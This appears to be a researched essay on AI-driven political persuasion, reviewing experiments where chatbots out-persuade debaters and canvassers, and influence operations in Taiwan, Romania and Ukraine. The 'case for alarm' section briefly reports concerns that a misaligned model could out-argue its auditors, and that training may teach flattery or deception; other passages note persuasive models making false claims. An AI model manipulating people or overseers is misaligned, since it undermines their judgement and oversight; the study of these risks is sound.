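Doorstep conversations are slow and expensive, and chatbots remove that limit. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

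The researchers found that post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Prompting, the instructions given to the model, raised it by up to 27%. The best prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked it to be as persuasive as possible.

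One kind of post-training used a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that the second model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. A government therefore doesn't need the largest model, or its owner's permission, to build a persuasive chatbot.

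Model size and personal information mattered less. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. Giving it information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1. The methods ranged from telling the model the participant's opinion and the reasons for it to training it on data that also included age, gender, ideology and party.

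These figures count against the PLA proposals to profile every target and write to each one differently. They suggest that a sentence in the prompt asking for more facts adds several times as much persuasion as a profile does. But the evidence on tailoring is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies in which tailoring added about 3 points and others in which it added little or nothing. The experiments also tested only political arguments. An intelligence service that knew about an officer's debts could use them to blackmail him, but that would be coercion rather than persuasion. Profiles may also help an attacker choose whom to contact, which is separate from tailoring the message.

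More persuasive models were often less accurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The models' persuasiveness depended on how many claims they made, whether true or false. A model told to make things up produced more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### Against advertisements, debaters and canvassers

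*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising. In August 2025, the researchers assigned 12,988 people to a chatbot, a video or a control condition. Chatbots raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5. Chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault blanked out the video, so the researchers used an adjusted result from an earlier study.

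A conversation also takes up more of a person's attention than a short video, so some of the chatbots' lead may come from the time people spent with them rather than from skill. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, so these figures don't show whether the changes lasted. The request for facts did not help every model, and it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

The short video advertisement moved opinion on tuition fees by 13.5 points, while the advertisements in Coppock and colleagues' study barely moved votes for president. People probably have firmer views about whom to vote for than about tuition rules. A soldier's or citizen's loyalty in a war is likely to be firmer still, so large effects on policy questions are a poor guide to how easily that loyalty could be changed.

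*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test of AI's persuasive skill. In four experiments, 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI model or a human, without being told which. The humans included canvassers from a British fundraising firm and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect on opinions about British policy, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

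| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their score rose slightly, to 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation, about 37 for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the slowed one, accounted for much of its lead. So the AI's advantage comes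 mainly from quantity, though a real propagandist would have no reason to slow it down.

The effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with experts, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. AI's lasting effect is small, but notable for a chat of about 15 minutes.

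### From opinions to actions

A government that wants an enemy to stop fighting needs to change what people do, so effects on behaviour matter more than effects on opinion. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models asked 14,779 British adults to support one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as signing a petition only if they entered their names and email addresses on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. It also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by about 5% of the bonus money participants could give.

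Effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour. The correlation between the two was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither is distinguishable from zero. With so few conditions the researchers could have missed a moderate link, but another result also suggests that attitude change is a poor guide to behaviour. The prompt that asked for facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst of the eight at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

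Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among those who already did. AI may therefore be more useful for getting an enemy's existing dissenters to act than for converting its loyal soldiers. But the finding may not extend to desertion, because signing a petition takes a minute and a soldier who deserts can be shot.

The last experiment in the contest with experts used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The lack of a detectable lasting effect would matter little to an attacker who needed someone to act only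 once.

Another experiment, listed by Bengio and colleagues, bears on the claim that false information can steer a decision. In it, 108 people worked for half an hour on realistic tasks involving long documents, with small cash incentives. A model's attempts at sabotage raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. The sample was small and there was no comparison with a human saboteur. A staff officer in a headquarters could also check with colleagues and other sources, at least if there was time. Even so, the experiment is closer to the problem of a misled staff officer than any study of political opinion is.

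### The case for alarm

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to persuade better than the most skilled people. AI has reached this level in typed conversations between strangers, at least compared with the debaters and canvassers in these experiments. Experienced negotiators, politicians, or a friend the person already trusts might do better. The experiments ended in May 2026, so later models may be more persuasive than the ones tested.

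Hackenburg and colleagues note that researchers and AI developers have warned about AI's ability to persuade. One worry is that political contests will be decided by who has the best AI rather than who has the better case. Wealthy states, parties and companies could replace their human persuaders with AI, and people who run scams or spread disinformation would no longer be limited by how many people they could hire. Equal access would not solve the problem, because the companies that supply the models could decide which positions the models argue for.

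People's ability to spot falsehoods offers little protection. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied. Labels don't seem to help much either, since people find messages about as persuasive when they know AI wrote them.

Safety researchers also worry about models whose aims differ from their owners'. A model that could out-argue any human might persuade its auditors to approve it. Bengio and colleagues warn that current training methods may accidentally increase this risk. A model trained to produce answers that people rate highly may learn to flatter or mislead them because that earns good ratings.

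Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks from more capable models. Most such measures are voluntary. Persuasion is hard to cover in these frameworks because researchers disagree about where legitimate argument ends and manipulation begins. A model that can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory can probably talk someone into one. Bengio and colleagues add that tests of a model's persuasive ability may overstate or understate its effect outside the laboratory, so it is hard to know at what score a company should withhold a model.

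### From one conversation to a whole country

Sceptics reply that the experiments made persuasion easy. Participants had agreed to talk and were paid for it, nobody from the other side answered the AI's claims, and participants risked nothing by changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this, noting that it is hard to get people to debate politics with a stranger for a quarter of an hour without paying them.

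The objection stands despite AI's lead over human persuaders. The comparison was fair, because the humans in the experiments had the same captive audience, but it shows only that AI is perhaps one and a half to three times as persuasive. If human campaigners have almost no effect on votes in a real general election, three times that effect is still almost nothing. AI's advantage matters more where human persuasion already works, as it does on less familiar questions and before people have heard rival arguments.

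A simple formula helps to show how much depends on reach:

*average shift in a population = share reached × shift among those reached × fraction that lasts*

Suppose an influence campaign gets 5% of a country's adults to talk to a chatbot, the chatbot shifts their opinions by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 40% of that shift lasts. The average lasting shift across all adults is 0.05 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.2 points. The 10 points and the 40% are close to what the 2025 experiments found after a month, but the 5% is a guess. If rival messages cut the initial shift to 6 points, the average falls to 0.12. A chatbot twice as persuasive would raise the original 0.2 to only 0.4.

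An adversary that controlled a widely used assistant could increase both the number of people it reached and how much of the effect lasted. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they start those conversations themselves. If the assistant reached 60% of adults and repeated its message often enough to preserve 80% of a 10-point shift, the average shift across all adults would be 4.8 points. Researchers don't yet know whether repetition preserves the effect in this way. Open propaganda would also soon attract attention, so the adversary might have to settle for a subtler 3-point shift, which would reduce the average to 1.4 points. But in an experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about social media with help from a biased AI. Their views moved by 13 points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias.

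That kind of control would be hard to get, and a country at war would probably block an assistant it knew its enemy controlled. The danger is greater before a war, or if the enemy has secretly tampered with a model that people trust.

A national average can also hide an effect on a small but important group. A campaign that reached only 300 air-defence officers in a country of 20 million adults would hardly change the average, but it could matter a great deal if it led 30 of them to stay at home on the night of an attack. The attacker would have to find those officers, get them talking and persuade them to take a far greater risk than signing a petition. No experiment has tested whether AI can do that.

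## Whether influence operations have changed elections or wars

Unlike experiments, real elections and wars have no control group. Nobody can rerun a Taiwanese election without the Chinese accounts and compare the results. Governments and companies therefore report what they can count, such as posts, views and deleted accounts. These figures measure how active an attacker was and, at best, how many people saw his work. They don't measure whether it changed votes or policy, and a forged document read by one minister may have more effect than a video with a million views.

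Publicly known operations are also a biased sample, because clumsy ones are easier to catch. Suppose states run 100 operations and ten of them change something important. If investigators catch 60% of the failures but only 20% of the successes, they find 54 failures and two successes. They might conclude that fewer than 4% of operations work, when 10% do. The bias is probably smaller for mass persuasion, since an operation has to be seen by millions of people to sway them. It is larger for deception aimed at a single official.

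People can come to distrust a government without foreign influence, so their distrust is not enough to show that an influence operation caused it. At an August 2026 forum covered by Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, a communications scholar presented a survey on COVID-19 vaccines. People's opinion of how the US government had handled the pandemic was linked to whether they accepted both the American Moderna vaccine and the British AstraZeneca one. Their opinion of the British government was not linked to whether they accepted the British vaccine. She saw this as a possible trace of Chinese messages that America can't be trusted. She may be right, but the reported findings do not compare people who saw such messages with people who didn't.

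### Taiwan

Taiwan is probably the best place to look for an effect. China claims the island, shares a language with it and has spent years trying to sway its voters. Before the January 2024 presidential election, a Chinese network of fake accounts called Spamouflage used AI-generated newsreaders to spread a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) quotes an analysis that found "practically no engagement from organic users", meaning real people. Microsoft also found a recording, probably made with AI, in which the businessman Terry Gou seemed to endorse another candidate. YouTube removed it before many people had heard it.

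Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing calls a separatist, won with 40% of the vote in a three-way race. His Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) lost its majority in parliament, but it had governed for eight years and had many domestic critics. In a survey that autumn by the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a Taiwanese government think tank, about 68% of respondents said they would be willing to fight if China attacked. That is easy to say in a survey, and far fewer could prove willing in a war. Still, the result doesn't suggest that years of Chinese messaging had broken Taiwan's will to fight.

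The activity has grown since. Lee (2026), in *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections*, reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million disputed or false items from China in the first nine months of 2026, up 48% on a year earlier. The bureau said China was using AI to make videos and, for planning, to gather polling data and candidates' policies. Beijing has previously denied interfering in Taiwan's elections. In March 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported removing a network from China that posed as Taiwanese users and criticised the DPP. According to Jao, the network had spent about $15,000 on advertisements and seems to have relied on manual coordination rather than automation.

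Taiwan elected its mayors and county chiefs on 28 November 2026. A week earlier, *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, described how officials had flagged nearly 2,700 suspicious accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based platform. One official said such accounts often posed as ordinary Taiwanese interested in fortune-telling, then criticised the government and said they would not vote. Meta removed the accounts but disputed the officials' account, saying that none had posted about the election and most had no followers. Many were also badly disguised, since 74% of one group of 2,400 gave China as their location.

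Other accounts reached more people. Taiwan told Meta that about 260 accounts had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, mostly against the DPP, and that the videos had drawn 2.35 million interactions. That is about 1,100 per video, though some may have come from other fake accounts or from people mocking the videos. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reports that Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found that posts from just 100 suspected accounts attracted more than 25 million views. A count of removed accounts would have missed the importance of this much smaller group, because the thousands of accounts that were easiest to identify had almost no audience.

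Researchers at Vanderbilt University studied the autumn's accounts with Doublethink Lab. webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) summarises their findings, which first appeared in The New York Times. Some accounts spent months posting provocative AI-made images on Instagram before introducing politics on Threads. Others pretended to support the DPP while interacting with pro-China accounts. The researchers call some of them "cyberborgs" because people wrote the posts and used AI to make the pictures. These accounts are close to the believable personas that PLA researchers had asked for.

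The DPP, the party under attack, did rather well in the election. *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (Sondagio, 2026) reports that it won ten of the 22 posts, up from five in 2022, and 48.0% of the vote against 46.9% for the opposition Kuomintang, which favours closer ties with Beijing. Turnout in the six largest cities was 65%, compared with about 60% in 2022, so a campaign to keep people at home is unlikely to have succeeded. The DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, Puma Shen, lost, but *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* (Wu, 2026) describes him as an initial long shot who ran in a Kuomintang stronghold while China sanctioned and investigated him.

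These results make a large effect in China's favour unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. The DPP might have done even better without the accounts, and Wu notes that voters were more concerned with local issues than with China. Small effects could still matter in close races. The DPP won Yunlin county by 173 votes out of roughly 350,000, and a court recount begins on 7 December. If that margin is right, 87 voters changing sides, or about one in 4,000, would have reversed the result, and no survey could detect an effect that small.

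It is also hard to tell how much of the false information came from China. By mid-November, Taiwanese police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation and referred 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, for further investigation. Chew (2026), in *Tackling doubt and distrust*, quotes a senior police official who said the origin was hard to determine because people hide their location. Several experts told her that the aim may be to spread distrust and fatigue rather than to help a candidate. An election result is a poor test of whether that aim was achieved, and a count of posts cannot show slow damage to trust. Showing that would take repeated surveys and some way to separate the effect of Chinese messages from that of Taiwan's own political quarrels.

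### The GoLaxy files

The most detailed evidence of Chinese ambitions for personal targeting comes from the files of GoLaxy, a private Chinese firm with ties to the state, which Goldstein and Benson present in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The files describe a system that harvests data on people, builds profiles of them and sends out AI-written propaganda. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that the company had gathered information on 117 members of the US Congress. The files also describe work on Hong Kong after China imposed its national security law there in 2020, and on Taiwan around the 2024 election.

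GoLaxy told the newspaper that it had built no bot network and had done no work on Hong Kong or elections. Internal files are better evidence of what a company was building than military journals are, but a firm seeking state contracts has good reason to make its products sound finished. The profiles of American politicians show that the firm collected data, but they aren't evidence that it sent the politicians anything. Even if the files are accurate about Hong Kong and Taiwan, they show only that GoLaxy ran operations there, not that they changed how anyone voted.

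The Vanderbilt team began studying the 2026 elections because of these files, so it had reason to look for messages aimed at people with particular views. According to webindia123, the team did not establish that any such targeting took place. GoLaxy may have hidden it well, or the targeting may be less advanced than advertised. The experiments on tailoring suggest that it would have made the messages only slightly more persuasive anyway.

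### The 2024 elections and Romania

In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. That month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Biden won the primary easily, and the consultant behind the call was working for a rival Democrat, not a foreign state.

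Later studies found little evidence that AI had decided any of these contests. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, examined 112 national elections from January 2023 onwards and found signs of AI interference in 19. It found no clear difference between the results and those expected from polls. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 cases of political AI content from the 2024 elections. Half were not meant to deceive, and the researchers thought most of the rest would have been cheap to produce without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year.

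These findings are strong evidence against the predictions for 2024, but weaker evidence against predictions for later years, because the models of 2024 were much less capable than later ones. Researchers also had little access to private messages, and they can't use polls to detect an operation that had already influenced the respondents.

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the hardest case for the sceptics to explain. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put below 10%, won the first round on 24 November with about 23%. He had reported spending nothing on his campaign. The government then released intelligence documents describing about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and payments of about $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted him. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled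 the election.

The court's ruling mentions AI but does not show what it contributed. The intelligence documents mostly describe older methods, such as coordinated accounts, undeclared payments and influencers who did not say they were campaigning. TikTok's recommendation software, which decides what each user sees, probably mattered a great deal, but a foreign power can exploit it without building generative AI. The foreign role is also partly uncertain. The Romanian outlet Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced the money for one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate.

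No published study shows how many of Georgescu's votes came from the covert campaign. Romania barred him from the May 2025 rerun, and George Simion, a nationalist who had backed him, won its first round with about 41% before losing the run-off. Much of the anger behind Georgescu's vote was evidently real and outlasted his TikTok campaign. But a little-known candidate has to get noticed before he can win over angry voters, and covert promotion may well have got Georgescu noticed. That would be consistent with the experiments, which found that people were easier to persuade when they had heard little beforehand.

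The operation also changed the election indirectly, because a court responded by cancelling the national vote. An adversary that wants to damage trust in democracy may gain almost as much from a cancelled election as from a stolen one. The Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional lawyers, later warned that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

### Ukrainian morale

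The clearest attempt to win a war with a forgery came on 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Hackers put a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24, in which he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head was too large for the body and the voice sounded wrong. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky quickly posted a real one in reply. No unit is known to have surrendered because of the deepfake.

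The Zelensky fake was crude, so its failure is weak evidence that the far better fakes AI can make now would also fail. The warning and the prompt reply would help against a good fake too, but both depended on Zelensky being free, alive and online. Strikes on communications, as in the PLA plan for Taipei, could leave the real leader unable to answer.

AI content about Ukraine has since become more convincing. In autumn 2025, videos made with text-to-video tools showed Ukrainian soldiers weeping, complaining that officers had forced them to the front, or surrendering in large groups at the besieged city of Pokrovsk. The videos exploited real grievances, since Ukraine was short of men and conscription had become deeply unpopular.

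Ukrainian resolve has declined on some measures. In May 2022, 82% of respondents told the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology that Ukraine should give up no territory, even if the war lasted longer. By December 2024 the figure was 51%. Gallup found that the share who wanted to fight until victory fell from 73% in 2022 to 24% in 2025, when 69% wanted a negotiated end as soon as possible. Most Ukrainians were still far from willing to surrender, as about three quarters rejected Russia's peace terms in the Kyiv institute's 2025 surveys.

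This decline can't simply be credited to AI, because over the same period Ukrainians lived through heavy casualties, a failed counteroffensive, missile attacks on their power stations and doubts about American aid. Desertion is a better measure of the will to fight than a survey answer, and by late 2024 Ukraine had charged more than 100,000 soldiers under its desertion laws. Soldiers and their lawyers mostly blamed exhaustion and the lack of any date for going home. The videos may have made this worse, which would support the claim that influence operations make military force more effective, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the war.

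### Western decisions on aid

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation that tracks the fighting daily, makes the best case that Russian influence has mattered. Its analysts Nataliya Bugayova and Frederick Kagan base their argument in *Denying Russia's Only Strategy for Success* (2024) on the two sides' resources. Ukraine's backers and their Asian allies have a combined economy of more than $63 trillion, against about $1.9 trillion for Russia. Russia therefore can't win if they commit seriously to Ukraine's defence, so it needs them to decide not to. Moscow tries to convince them that Ukraine can't win, that helping it risks nuclear war, and that Russia's claims are partly fair. On this view, every month Western governments spent debating tanks, aircraft or long-range missiles gave Russian troops time they could not have gained by fighting.

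The argument closely matches the theory of reflexive control and fits the events. Western governments often hesitated for months to send a weapon, citing the risk of escalation, then sent it, and the response they feared did not follow.

But leaders can hesitate without having been manipulated. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads, and a leader who fears them may be judging the risk correctly. Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that American intelligence at one point in autumn 2022 put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50%. If that estimate was sound, Russia deterred its opponents rather than deceiving them. Domestic politics also played a large part. A dispute in Congress over the Mexican border was a major cause of the longest American delay, from October 2023 to April 2024.

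AI seems to have played a small part. Russia made its threats through President Vladimir Putin's speeches, nuclear exercises and missile launches. Many of the delays over heavy weapons came in 2022, before generative AI was widely used. Even if the institute is right about Russian influence, most of that influence depended on Russia's ability to use force.

Two incidents show how AI might be useful in influence operations. Late in 2023 a false story that Zelensky's associates had bought two yachts with American aid spread from an obscure video to DC Weekly, a fake American news site with Russian ties. The story reached the people deciding on aid. Senator Thom Tillis said colleagues had raised the yachts in their discussions, although Congress later passed the aid by a large majority. In September 2024 an unknown caller used a live deepfake of Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba,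 on a video call with Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee. The caller pressed Cardin on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, and Cardin became suspicious and ended the call. A better-briefed impostor with a less obvious question might have learned something useful or planted a false belief.

### What the companies see

AI companies can watch operators at work, which outside researchers can't. Their reports show AI helping with many routine tasks. According to Jao, OpenAI's reports of February and June 2026 cover operations linked to China that used language models for planning as well as writing, and whose targets included Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and American policy debates. Jao also describes a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles, which accidentally published a line from an AI prompt. The line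 asked for a rewrite for Taiwanese readers, in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and in no more than 500 words. Someone deleted it within two minutes, but it stayed in the post's editing history.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russians ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local staff did much of the research, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to fake leaked documents.

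Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The six-step scale measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report of this kind, in May 2024, had scored above 2. Category 5 normally means that prominent people have amplified a story, and the top category is for operations that cause a policy change or a risk of violence. The scale therefore mostly measures spread and gives little indication of how many people believed what they read.

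The Iranian campaign used seven fake Western journalists, and editors at real outlets accepted their work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that they produced nearly 100 articles, with more appearing after war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that efforts to place stories in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. These campaigns gained more from an outlet's existing audience and reputation than from more automated posts.

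In their internal reports, the operators claimed successes, including a response from a member of the European Parliament. These claims need checking because people tend to present their own work favorably to their superiors. OpenAI investigated the impact, but it has an interest in showing that it catches offenders. It can also see only how its own models are used, and no AI company can see what an operator does with a freely available model on his own computers.

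*Generative Propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, measures more directly what AI adds. It examines DC Weekly, the site that had carried the yacht story, before and after the site began using OpenAI's models in September 2023. AI let the site publish more articles, on a wider range of subjects. American readers who were shown articles from both periods found the later ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. The comparison can't show whether the extra articles changed any reader's vote or view of Ukraine, because the participants read what the researchers gave them, and most Americans never visited the site.
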